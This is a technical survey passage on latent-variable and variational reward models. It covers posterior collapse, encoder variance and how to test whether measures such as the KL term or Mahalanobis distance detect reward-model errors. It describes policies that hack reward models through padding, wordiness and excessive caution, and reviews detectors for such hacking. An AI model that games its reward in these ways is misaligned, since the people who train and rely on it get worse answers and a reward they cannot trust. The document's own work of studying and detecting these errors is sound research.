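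A narrow Gaussian doesn't make the reward reliable either. Even when a person's answers identify their preferences precisely, the decoder still has to extrapolate to kinds of responses missing from the training data. And if all annotators favored padded answers, the decoder rewards padding whatever the latent. As with the response encoder, the spread over latents reveals neither problem.

### Why a trained encoder may have the wrong variance

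A trained encoder learns the exact variance only if the loss weighs the answers against the prior as Bayes' rule does. This requires summing the prediction losses for all the answers the encoder reads and giving the KL term a weight of 1. In the language experiments, each training example instead has one choice to predict, and the KL term has a fixed weight $\beta$.

The Gaussian model shows the effect. The following calculation is an illustration and not a published result. With the decoder fixed at the true relation between taste and answers, noise of variance $v$ in the latent adds $v/8$ to the average loss for predicting one answer. Balancing this against the KL term, as in the calculation for the response encoder, gives a best variance of

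$$v = \frac{4\beta}{1+4\beta}.$$

Again, the formula does not include the number of answers. With $\beta = 0.25$, the best variance is 0.5, which is correct for someone who has given four answers but too small for someone who has given one and too large for someone who has given twelve. More answers still improve the mean, and therefore the predictions, but they do not change the variance. With the Bradley-Terry loss, as with the response encoder, the variance is also smallest near a probability of 0.5, which is often where the model has the least information about the person.

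The published values of $\beta$ are far below those that would give a correct variance. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 for *Pets* and 0 for both UF-P datasets. When $\beta$ is zero there is no KL penalty, and since noise in the latent only makes predictions worse, the best standard deviation is zero. The accuracy gains on those datasets are therefore evidence that the mean of the latent is useful, but not that the standard deviation measures uncertainty.

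A developer can get a meaningful variance by summing the prediction losses over the $n$ answers in the set and setting $\beta$ to 1 or, equivalently, by averaging the losses and setting $\beta$ to $1/n$. Either choice gives the exact variance in the Gaussian model. In a real model, the encoder still has to generalise to new people, and the true distribution over their tastes may not be Gaussian.

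Poddar and colleagues report that accuracy rose with the number of answers in a task where a simulated robot tidies a kitchen. They explain that some questions reveal nothing about the user and leave the latent with a high variance, so a longer list is more likely to include a useful question. That explanation is plausible, but accuracy would rise in the same way if only the latent means improved.

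### Choosing which questions to ask

In *Pets*, asking someone to choose between a cat and a dog reveals the person's type, but asking about a bird and a rabbit doesn't. Poddar and colleagues use the encoder to find informative questions automatically, by looking for the set whose answers have the highest mutual information with the latent.

Their program samples many candidate sets of questions and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (four patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). A set scores well if different answers lead to narrow Gaussians that lie far apart. The search runs once after training, and every new person then gets the same questions. In the simulated control tasks, policies performed as well with the selected questions as with about twice as many random ones.

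The calculation treats all patterns of answers as equally likely, which can make a useless question look good. Nobody in *Pets* prefers rabbits to birds, so training doesn't constrain the encoder's output for that answer. If the output happens to lie far from the others, the question appears to separate two kinds of people, when it actually provides no information because everyone answers it the same way. Even a question that splits people evenly provides at most 0.69 nats. Weighting each answer by its predicted probability would largely solve this problem.

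The widths of the Gaussians also affect the result. If the encoder makes them far too narrow, even a small shift in the mean separates them completely, so a weak question appears to provide close to the full 0.69 nats.

A developer could also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. In the exact Gaussian model, the first answer provides 0.11 nats and the thirteenth only 0.03.

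### Posterior collapse

The decoder can often predict a choice fairly well from the prompt and response alone. If the latent is noisy early in training, the decoder may learn to ignore it. The encoder then gets no gradient from the prediction loss, only from the KL term. This causes posterior collapse, and the model gives everyone the same rewards.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, worked out exactly when this happens if both the encoder and the decoder are linear and the target is a continuous quantity. Let $s$ measure how strongly one direction of the input is related to the target, and let $\eta$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the decoder assumes in the target. With the encoder's variance held at the prior's, the corresponding latent dimension collapses if

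$$s \le \sqrt{\beta}\,\eta.$$

Suppose two directions have strengths of 0.5 and 0.1, and $\eta$ is 1. At $\beta = 0.04$ the threshold is 0.2, so the first dimension survives and the second collapses. Any $\beta$ below 0.01 keeps both. Wang and Ziyin trace the collapse to the part of the KL term that penalises the means. In their model, a small enough $\beta$ always prevents collapse at the minimum of the loss.

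Variational preference learning can collapse even when $\beta$ is small. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the method with two Llama 3 models, and it collapsed on UF-P-4 at every $\beta$ they tried, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. At these settings, even a KL of 1,000 nats would add at most 0.03 to the loss, so the penalty seems too weak to explain the collapse unless the encoder had already stopped helping the predictions. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices and the difficulty of compressing varied text make the latent unstable, so the decoder learns to ignore it.

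They support the diagnosis in two ways. The means and log variances varied somewhat between people early in training, then drifted to about 0, the value both have in the prior. Replacing a person's latent with a random sample from the prior also barely changed the predicted probability of that person's choices.

### Using reversed choices to prevent collapse

Kim and Kim based their remedy on an experiment with *Pets*. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons, which creates a fictitious person with the opposite tastes. With Llama-3.2-3B, where the latent worked, this reversed the sign of the means and left the log variances almost unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither changed, which indicates collapse. The exact Gaussian model behaves like the working encoder, because reversing every answer changes the sign of the answers' sum but not the number of answers.

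Swap-guided preference learning trains the encoder to behave this way. An extra loss is lowest when the means for the real and the fictitious person point in opposite directions and the log variances point in the same direction. Two further changes give the latent more influence and flexibility:

- A short series of learned shifts and scalings, called a normalising flow, turns the Gaussian sample into a sample from a more complex distribution. Features that change sign when the choices are reversed control the shifts, and features that stay the same control the scalings.
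- The decoder uses the latent to rescale and shift the response's vector, instead of receiving the two side by side.

The table shows results with Llama-3.2-3B. Each cell gives accuracy, then the percentage of active units, which are latent dimensions whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across the evaluation data. A plain reward model scored 62.3% on UF-P-2 and 57.1% on UF-P-4.

| $\beta$ | Variational, UF-P-2 | Swap-guided, UF-P-2 | Variational, UF-P-4 | Swap-guided, UF-P-4 |
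|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 62.0 / 0 | 62.6 / 73 | 56.9 / 0 | 61.5 / 77 |
| 0.000003 | 62.4 / 88 | 63.3 / 93 | 57.0 / 0 | 61.6 / 82 |
| 0.00003 | 62.3 / 14 | 62.7 / 70 | 57.0 / 0 | 61.6 / 77 |

The swap-guided method gained about 4.5 points over both alternatives on UF-P-4, but a point or less on UF-P-2. These scores aren't comparable with the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported for UF-P-2. The plain model scored about 50% on their version of the data and 62% here, so the test pairs must differ.

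The middle row for UF-P-2 shows that a latent can be active without being useful. Under variational preference learning, 88% of the dimensions varied, but accuracy was the same as the plain model's. This may be because the encoder reads the questions as well as the answers, so its means can vary simply because people answered different questions.

Counting active units can also make a working encoder look collapsed, because the threshold of 0.005 is absolute. Suppose a mean varies across people with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the encoder's own standard deviation is 0.001. The latent can then distinguish many people and its KL is about 6.4 nats, but the variance of the mean is only 0.0025, so the dimension counts as inactive. When $\beta$ is very small, the KL penalty does little to stop an encoder from using such a small scale. Kim and Kim's other evidence makes this unlikely for UF-P-4,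 but a developer who relies on active units alone could make this mistake.

The remedy's extra loss and flow depend on each other. With Llama-3.1-8B on UF-P-4, the extra loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, and the flow alone reached 59.1%. Together they reached 62.1%. The new decoder added almost nothing on clean data, but when the researchers reversed 25% of the choices and used the smaller language model, removing the decoder lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 58.1%. With only two to four comparisons per person, the method's lead over the plain model shrank to 1.2 points.

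The flow makes the final latent non-Gaussian, so the encoder's standard deviations don't describe its spread, and the simple KL formula doesn't apply to it. Kim and Kim's training loss instead estimates the KL from sampled latents, which can give a negative value for a single sample. To measure uncertainty, a developer would have to draw many final latents and measure their spread directly.

### A prior built from other people

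*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* tries to prevent collapse by changing the prior. In federated learning, each user's device, or client, trains on its own data and shares model updates instead of the data. A single client has few comparisons, so a standard Gaussian prior can easily dominate. The method replaces this prior with a mixture of other clients' latent Gaussians, and each client learns how much weight to give each of the others. Another loss pulls the clients' latents towards separate reference points, and a cap on the variance stops the encoder from widening its Gaussian to match the prior.

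In the tests, half of the clients had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with those of a fixed baseline. With Gemma-2B and ten clients, the new method won 73.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96.3% on harmlessness, while the version with a standard Gaussian prior won 66.8% and 89.2%. In a separate test with 20 clients, the standard-prior version's win rate on helpfulness fell from 56.2% to 49.3% on clients left out of training, while the new method's fell from 65.3% to 63.2%.

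The paper attributes the weaker results to posterior collapse, based on plots in which the two groups' latents overlap. But the standard version still beat federated methods without a latent by 14 points or more on helpfulness with Gemma-2B and ten clients. A fully collapsed latent shouldn't give such an advantage, so the collapse was probably partial.

It is also unclear how the latent personalizes the reward. In the printed formula, it adds one fixed amount to the score for choosing the first response and a second fixed amount to the score for choosing the other, regardless of what the responses contain. With one latent per client, this could make a client favor whichever response is listed first, but it could not make the client favor harmless answers.

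The mixture prior changes what the KL term measures. A client that gives nearly all the weight to one similar client can have a KL close to zero even though its latent describes its preferences well. A low KL is therefore no longer a sign of collapse, nor is a high KL a measure of how much the model has learned about the person.

### Collapse in control tasks

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports that variational preference learning also collapsed outside language models, in simulated control tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions. Poddar and colleagues had obtained good results in simpler control tasks, where they trained the prior's mean and variance along with the encoder and repeatedly raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training.

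Kalra and colleagues also raise two practical objections. Many datasets don't record who made which comparison, so the method can't use them. They also say that the encoder needs a fixed number of answers from each new person, but this depends on the encoder's design. The self-attention layer in the language experiments combined sets of two to eight answers on UF-P-4.

### Checking for collapse

A model can have high average accuracy even when its latent has collapsed. In *Pets*, people disagree about only one of the six pairs of animals. If all pairs are equally common, a model that knows the shared preferences but has to guess between cats and dogs is right about 92% of the time. A developer should therefore run the following checks on people held out from training and, where possible, on comparisons they disagree about.

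| Measurement | Latent in use | Collapsed latent | Active but unused latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL in each dimension, with a standard Gaussian prior | Above 0 in some dimensions | Close to 0 in all | Above 0 in some dimensions |
| Prediction loss with another person's latent | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Encoder means after reversing a person's answers | Change | Unchanged | May or may not change |
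| Variance as the person gives more answers | Should fall | Stays at 1 | May or may not fall |

KL values are easy to record, but they don't show whether a latent is useful or encodes irrelevant details. To find out, the developer can score each person's new comparisons first with that person's own latent and then with someone else's. If people fall into two equally common types, half of the random swaps are between people of the same type and should change nothing. With a perfect model, the other half would reverse every prediction on comparisons where the types disagree, so average accuracy on those comparisons would fall from 100% to about 50%. Swapping only between people known to have different tastes gives a clearer result.

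Reversing a person's answers keeps the questions the same, so any change in the latent must come from the answers. For a model trained with the swap-guided loss, a sign change in the means is weak evidence because the loss directly rewards it. The developer should also check that the predicted choices reverse, at least on pairs on which people disagree.

To test the variance, researchers should give the encoder growing subsets of the same person's answers, such as two, four and eight. A constant variance doesn't prove collapse, since a fixed $\beta$ can cause it even when the means are informative. A falling variance doesn't prove that the widths are correct, either.

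A stricter test compares the fall in variance with the squared change in the mean. In the exact Gaussian model, the variance falls by 0.25, from 0.5 after four answers to 0.25 after twelve, and the squared change in the mean between those points also averages 0.25. If a trained encoder's variance measures doubt correctly, the two numbers should also match on average over many people. If the average squared change is much larger than the fall in variance, the encoder was overconfident after the first four answers. An encoder trained with $\beta$ close to zero will probably fail this test, because its variances are tiny from the start while its means keep moving.

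## Testing whether a latent measure predicts reward errors

A latent measure works as a warning if it tends to be higher for responses that the reward model gets wrong than for those it gets right. A developer can check this with about a thousand labelled cases. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher value than a randomly chosen correct case. It is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one. Some shortcuts in the test design make a useless measure look good, and others make a good one look useless.

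### Fixing the measure and its direction

The developer should write down the exact measure before seeing any labels. Four candidates need only one trained reward model:

- the KL term of the response, summed over the latent dimensions
- the variance of the response's Gaussian, averaged over the dimensions
- the spread of sampled rewards, meaning the standard deviation of the reward over, say, 100 latents from that Gaussian
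- the Mahalanobis distance from a fixed set of reference responses, usually the SFT model's

The developer also has to decide in advance whether high or low values of the measure count as a warning. In the toy calculation for comparisons, the Gaussian was narrowest for the least certain pairs, so a wide Gaussian does not always mean more uncertainty. Choosing the direction after seeing the results can turn an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6.

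Trying many variants has a similar effect. If the test set has 100 errors and 900 correct cases, the AUROC of a useless measure varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of ten unrelated useless measures typically reaches about 0.55. A developer comparing variants should choose the best on one labelled set and report its result on another.

### Deciding which rewards are wrong

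Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a single reward of 4.2 is neither right nor wrong. The natural unit is a pair of responses to the same prompt, and an error is a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. To test a policy's response, the developer can pair it with the SFT model's answer. The errors that matter most for reward hacking are those where the reward model scores the policy's response higher but careful judges prefer the SFT model's.

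The labels must come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. If the original annotators liked long answers, they would approve of the padding the reward model overrates, and the test would miss those errors. Better sources are programs that check mathematical answers, people with time to look up facts, and edits with a known effect, such as replacing the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one.

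Noisy labels can make a good measure look weak. Suppose the reward model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 pairs, and a measure has an AUROC of 0.9 for those errors. Suppose also that each pair has one label, which matches the majority view 75.5% of the time, as annotator agreement on Anthropic's data suggests. The reward model then disagrees with the labels on about 296 pairs but is wrong on only about a quarter of them. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the measure, its AUROC against these labels is 0.59. With a majority vote of five annotators, it is 0.70.

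Even simple tasks have this problem. In their 2018 image study, Alemi and colleagues show the test pictures their classifier got wrong with the greatest confidence and argue that most are mislabeled in the dataset.

The same approach works for a preference encoder, with one person's choice as the unit. The correct label is what that person chose, and the developer can ask some questions twice to see how consistent people are. The test should use people whose data was not used to train the encoder.

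### Separating familiar, unfamiliar and optimised responses

A developer should test the measure on three sets of cases. Held-out comparisons from the training source show whether it detects mistakes on familiar inputs, and comparisons on new topics or from other datasets show whether it detects them on unfamiliar ones. The third set is responses from a policy trained against this particular reward model, because that training can expose errors that rarely appear in other text. A developer can avoid training a policy by sampling many answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward, but this only tests answers that the SFT model could write.

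Pooling the sets can produce a good score for a measure that doesn't predict errors within any of them. For example, suppose the reward model gets 10% of 500 familiar pairs and 40% of 500 unfamiliar pairs wrong, and a measure is always higher for unfamiliar pairs but random within each set. Its AUROC is 0.5 on either set alone and 0.70 on the two together. The pooled score is higher only because the measure separates familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones, and the developer already knew which were which.

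Reinforcement learning creates the same problem. Late in training, errors are more common and the policy's responses are further from the SFT model's, so almost any measure that grows with the number of training steps will seem to predict errors. To avoid this, the developer can save the policy at several points and compute the AUROC separately for each.

### False alarms and discarded cases

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes it easy to compare between datasets. But a developer who acts on warnings also needs to know what fraction are false, which depends heavily on the error rate.

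Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses have a wrong reward, and a detector catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other responses. It flags 80 errors and 90 correct cases, so 47% of the 170 flagged responses have a wrong reward. The table applies the same detector to different error rates.

| Errors among 1,000 responses | Errors flagged | Correct cases flagged | Flags that are errors | Accuracy before and after discarding flagged cases |
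|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 90.0% → 97.6% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 50.0% → 81.8% |

If errors are rare, as they might be early in training, nearly all flagged responses have correct rewards. If half of the rewards are wrong, most flagged responses have wrong rewards, but so do about one in five unflagged responses.

The last column is useful because it shows the benefit of a filter directly. The developer should report it with the share of cases discarded, since a filter that discards nearly everything can reach a high accuracy. Discarding the same number of cases at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a filter should at least do better than that.

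### Simpler measures for comparison

A latent measure has to do better than alternatives that a developer could use without a Gaussian latent:

- **Reward margin.** The difference between the two rewards is free. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are well calibrated, a pair with a predicted probability of 0.6 has a 40% chance of being an error, and a small margin is already a good warning.
- **Response length.** Many known reward errors involve padding, so the number of words may predict them as well as a 128-dimensional latent does.
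- **Ensemble disagreement.** Several reward models with different random seeds cost more to train, but their disagreement estimates model uncertainty, which the width of a single encoder's Gaussian does not.

The developer should measure disagreement on the margins, since models whose scores differ only by a constant predict the same preferences. *RewardUQ* also limits such offsets during training with a penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero. It notes that developers often overlook this step.

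The latent measure may have a good AUROC only because it correlates with the margin or the length. The KL term, for example, can rise simply because the reward is high. To check whether the latent measure adds information, the developer can group cases with similar margins and lengths and compute the AUROC within each group. The developer can also fit a logistic regression that predicts errors from the simple measures, then add the latent measure and see whether the predictions improve on new cases.

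Alemi and colleagues give a reason to expect little improvement on familiar inputs. They argue that if a network had a clear signal separating its right predictions from its wrong ones on data like its training set, training would have used that signal to correct the predictions. The argument doesn't apply to a policy's responses, because the reward model never trained on them.

### The KL term and predictive entropy on images

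In their 2018 study, Alemi and colleagues tested the KL term of individual inputs against actual mistakes, though in image classification rather than reward modeling. They used FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, and compared the KL term with the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread across many classes. Their baseline was a classifier without a bottleneck.

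The researchers first tested how well each measure separated the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. They then added four kinds of unfamiliar image to the test pictures and tested how well each measure told the unfamiliar images from the test pictures. The table gives the AUROC. The second column shows the ordinary classifier after temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant (here 100) before turning them into probabilities.

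| Task | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Ordinary classifier, scaled entropy | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find misclassified clothing | 0.913 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.847 |
| Find random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Find handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Find clothing flipped left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Find clothing flipped upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

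In the bottleneck model, the KL term was better than entropy at finding all four kinds of unfamiliar image but worse at finding mistakes. Scaled entropy from the ordinary classifier beat the KL term on noise and upside-down clothing, so a simple adjustment after training did about as well as the bottleneck. But that adjustment made entropy much worse at finding mistakes, which again shows that the two tasks need different measures.

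The study also gives error rates at a fixed threshold. Under the usual convention for that measure, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of correct predictions catches 55% of mistakes with entropy and 37% with the KL term. The classifier got about 720 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong. Entropy would therefore flag about 860 pictures, of which 46% are mistakes, and the KL term would flag about 730, of which 36% are mistakes. Discarding the flagged pictures would raise accuracy from 92.8% to 96.5% with entropy and to 95.1% with the KL term.

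The study's figures for the area under the precision-recall curve, with mistakes as the positive class, look wrong. This measure should summarise how many flags are justified. The study reports 3.8% for entropy, but random flagging would score about 7%. For unfamiliar images, which make up half of the mixture, the most accurate detectors score about 31%, which is what a perfect ranking would score if it were reversed. The calculation probably ranked the cases in the wrong order, which would make that column unreliable.

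The low scores for clothing images flipped left to right are weak evidence that the measure fails, because a mirrored shirt still looks like a shirt and its KL term barely changes. The KL term did rise markedly for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which the dataset almost always shows facing left.

In a smaller experiment in the appendix, Alemi and colleagues trained a version with a two-dimensional latent and examined the ten pictures with the highest KL terms among 10,000 normal and 10,000 upside-down ones. Five were upside down. The others were two unusual coats, a sandal that the classifier mistook for a sneaker, and two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers. The classifier labelled both trouser pictures correctly, so filtering out pictures with high KL terms would have discarded correct predictions along with the wrong one for the sandal.

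The advantage on unfamiliar images did not carry over to a harder dataset. In 2024, Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then tested whether each method could tell those photographs from house numbers (an easy task) and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes (a hard one). Their bottleneck had eight latent dimensions and a mixture of ten Gaussians as its prior. The scores are average AUROCs over ten training runs:

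| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Bottleneck with mixture prior | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Codebook method | 0.986 | 0.922 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |

The bottleneck did far worse than the ordinary network, although it classified the photographs almost as accurately. The codebook of reference distributions did best. How a developer represents the training latents therefore seems to matter more than whether the network has a bottleneck. Neither study used the fixed standard Gaussian of *InfoRM*, an even simpler reference than a mixture.

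For predicting mistakes on CIFAR-10, the codebook method scored 0.930 and the ensemble 0.951. The main comparison leaves out the plain bottleneck. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the codebook method slightly beat the ensemble (0.868 to 0.861), but only the ImageNet training included a loss that pushed misclassified images away from the codebook. A developer could try the same with a reward model by pushing wrongly ranked pairs away from the reference latents. The distance would then partly be a trained detector of errors, so independent test labels would matter even more.

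### The evidence that hacked responses are outliers

The most extensive evidence on detecting reward hacking with language reward models comes from Miao and colleagues. They report that reward-hacked responses lie far from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's latent space. They measure this with Mahalanobis distance, so the evidence doesn't directly concern the KL term. They also track the share of a policy's responses that are statistical outliers, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). A response counts as an outlier if no more than 1% of SFT responses would be expected to lie as far from the centre.

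The labels are the weakest part of the test. GPT-4 read the trained policy's responses and looked for patterns that earlier work had linked to reward hacking, including excessive caution, off-target answers, and wordy or repetitive text. Miao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such labels agree closely with human judgement. But the labels describe the style of a response, not whether its reward was wrong. A repetitive answer may be labelled as hacking even though the reward model correctly gave it a low score, while a fluent answer with an invented fact may get a high score and match none of the patterns.

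The patterns may also be easy to see in the latent because refusals and helpful answers differ greatly in ways that matter to human preferences. An encoder would probably place them far apart even if the reward model scored both correctly. A useful control would be to have GPT-4 label the SFT model's responses too. If its overcautious responses also lie far from the centre, the distance detects refusals whether or not a policy has exploited the reward.

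Much of the evidence is in plots. Some use t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping near neighbours together. It can exaggerate or shrink the gaps between groups, so the width of a gap on the plane doesn't reliably measure separation in the original space. Histograms of the Mahalanobis distance in the original space are more informative, and they show much larger distances for hacked responses than for normal ones. An AUROC for each histogram would let readers compare the distance with response length as a predictor of hacking. Length is an obvious alternative because wordiness is one of the patterns that GPT-4 looked for.

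Another difficulty is that a policy also moves away from the SFT model when it improves. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest deviation, in standard deviations, along any direction of the latent space. With a linear decoder, the reward depends only on position along one of these directions, so a response whose reward is four standard deviations above the SFT average has a distance of at least four, whether or not people like it.

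The number of dimensions affects how often real improvement triggers a false alarm. If the SFT latents are Gaussian and have 128 dimensions, their squared distance averages 128, and 1% exceed 168. A typical response would have to improve by about 6 standard deviations along the reward direction alone to cross that threshold. With two dimensions, the average is 2 and the threshold is 9.2, so 2.7 standard deviations would be enough.

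The real false-alarm rate may also differ from the nominal 1%. Miao and colleagues remove SFT samples outside a high-probability region so that the rest look more Gaussian. This makes the reference set tighter, so the detector could flag more than 1% of ordinary SFT responses as outliers. A developer can measure the real rate by running the detector on new, unfiltered SFT responses.

Miao and colleagues answer these doubts in several ways. They find the pattern with four language models and fifteen datasets, so it isn't peculiar to one training run. Their plots also distinguish the trained policy's hacked responses from its normal ones, which stay close to the SFT model's. If the distance measured only the amount of training, both groups should have moved. This is the strongest answer to the point about improvement, although it relies on GPT-4's labels to define the groups.

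Responses are more scattered in a standard reward model's hidden space than in InfoRM's latent space, and some of the outliers are not hacked. This supports the idea that compression makes the distance more informative. In a separate comparison, on Llama2-7B and one dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses, while Euclidean and cosine distance did not. Neither comparison shows whether the latent adds information beyond the reward margin, response length or ensemble disagreement.

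The results over time give some independent support. When a policy trains against a standard reward model, MOP rises sharply late in training, and the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, falls. With InfoRM, MOP stays low and the win rate doesn't fall on helpfulness prompts, while on harmlessness prompts a few outliers appear and the win rate falls slightly. GPT-4 compares whole answers without a list of hacking patterns, so this agreement is more convincing than the rise in MOP when outliers appear, which is true by definition. But the agreement is between averages over a policy's responses. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show that the distance can identify which of a single policy's responses were rewarded wrongly.

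A direct test could use the same trained models. The developer would take one saved policy, pair each of its answers with the SFT model's answer to the same prompt, and ask several people which is better without showing them the rewards. A pair would count as an error if the reward model disagreed with the majority. The developer could then compute the AUROCs of the distance, the KL term, the length and the margin from the same pairs.

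### Ensembles and Bayesian heads in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a reward model. None of them uses a Gaussian latent encoder:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable additions (LoRA) throughout the language model |
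| Dropout | 20 random masks that each switch off part of the final hidden vector of a model trained with direct preference optimisation |
| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian distribution over the weights of the final layer |

Each method assigns each response a reward and an uncertainty, which together form an interval. In this framework, a prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The framework counts how often the model is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong.

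The main score combines these counts. If the model ranks $T$ pairs correctly and $F$ wrongly, and is confident about $C_T$ of the correct ones and $C_F$ of the wrong ones, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident in 600 of those rankings and in 50 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.58. The score would fall to 0.40 if the model were confident in every ranking, and to 0 if it were confident in none. The score is therefore higher when a model is confident mainly in its correct rankings, but it also depends on accuracy and on how widely the developer scales the intervals.

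The framework also checks calibration. For point predictions, it compares the predicted probabilities with how often the preferred response wins. For intervals, it counts only the cases where the true frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. An interval from 0 to 1 would never fail that check, so a low interval error means little unless the model also makes many confident predictions.

The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from versions that another group had already trained on 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods rely on a frozen language model, and both did much better when that model had already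 been trained on preferences. With the general models, the adapters and dropout did better than either.

The main score improved less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The ensemble of heads also became badly calibrated at 32 billion parameters. The starting model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method.

These results set a clear standard for a latent encoder, but they cover only part of the test described above. RewardBench has independent labels and differs from the training data, so the study tests errors on unfamiliar comparisons. It leaves out reinforcement learning to keep its effects from obscuring the quality of the estimates. It therefore can't show whether an ensemble or a Bayesian head detects the errors that optimising a policy against the reward would expose.

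None of these studies tested whether the KL term of an individual response predicts reward errors. Alemi and colleagues tested the KL term on images, Miao and colleagues based their detector for language on a different measure, and *RewardUQ* compared methods without a latent encoder. A developer who wants to rely on the KL term should test it on their own reward model.

### Placing the distribution over the reward

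The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* shows what changes when the distribution describes the reward function instead of one response's latent. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden vector $z$, and the method estimates how uncertain each combination of weights still is after training. The uncertainty of the reward is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $H$ starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and grows with every training comparison, in the directions in which the two responses differ.

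As in the earlier Bayesian example, a thousand comparisons between prose answers would make the uncertainty small for prose but leave it unchanged for legal contracts.

The method can still be confidently wrong about padding if annotators consistently prefer it. It can also miss contracts if the frozen language model gives them almost the same hidden vectors as prose.

Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for the reward of each response. *RewardUQ* classes these variances as estimates of data uncertainty, since they describe noise in people's judgements. A large variance pulls the predicted preference towards 0.5, which would be correct for a question that divides annotators. But this gives no reason to expect a large variance when a response is of an unfamiliar kind.

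*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a distribution over rewards to step-by-step reasoning. Its reward models estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the correct answer. To measure the errors in these estimates, the researchers let a language model finish the solution several times and use its success rate as the label. With 16 attempts, the success rate has a standard error of up to 0.125, so the labels are noisy too.

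Errors were centred on zero for familiar problems and much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker language model finished the solutions, the reward models' scores were too high, because the training labels had come from a stronger model. A reward that is accurate for one policy can therefore be wrong for another, which is another reason to test a reward model on responses from the policy that will use it.

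The method keeps an ensemble of reward models and gives more weight to those that predict held-out success counts well. Suppose two models estimate the chance of success at 0.9 and 0.6, and 5 of 8 attempts succeed. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule gives the models weights of 0.11 and 0.89, so the combined reward is 0.63 instead of the unweighted average of 0.75. A second adjustment shifts some weight towards the lower estimate to counter optimism.

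A new problem has no success counts, so another network predicts the weights. Qiao and colleagues train it on held-out data, but this doesn't guarantee good weights on unfamiliar problems. The combined reward always lies between the lowest and highest estimates in the ensemble, so if every model's estimate for a solution is too high, no choice of weights can correct the error.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that resembles the one in InfoRM. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and its loss contains a KL divergence from a prior. But the Gaussian describes the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation, which the method converts into a distribution over the reward itself. The model learns from expert demonstrations, and the KL term measures how far they have moved its distribution over the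 reward from the prior.

Two details make the uncertainty more meaningful. The loss adds up the evidence from all demonstrations and gives the KL term a weight of 1, as Bayes' rule requires, so more data can narrow the distribution. The method also models how the uncertainties of different actions are related, which matters when a choice depends on the difference between their rewards. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Separate error bars leave out this correlation and would make the comparison look much less certain than it is.

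Bajgar and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, in which an encoder also output a mean and variance for each reward. That method tied the rewards to a single estimate of the future rewards, so its variances were much smaller than those of the true Bayesian posterior. Bajgar and colleagues check their own method in small grid worlds, where a slower sampling algorithm can approximate that posterior. This check is stricter than an AUROC because it tests the size of the uncertainty as well as the ranking of cases.

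The method still learns its uncertainty only where it has data. For situations the expert never visited, the paper recommends adding examples without demonstrations, so that the KL term keeps the reward there close to the prior and its uncertainty high. A developer could apply InfoRM's KL term to unlabelled policy responses in the same way, but this would lower their KL values, so an alarm set for high values would miss them.

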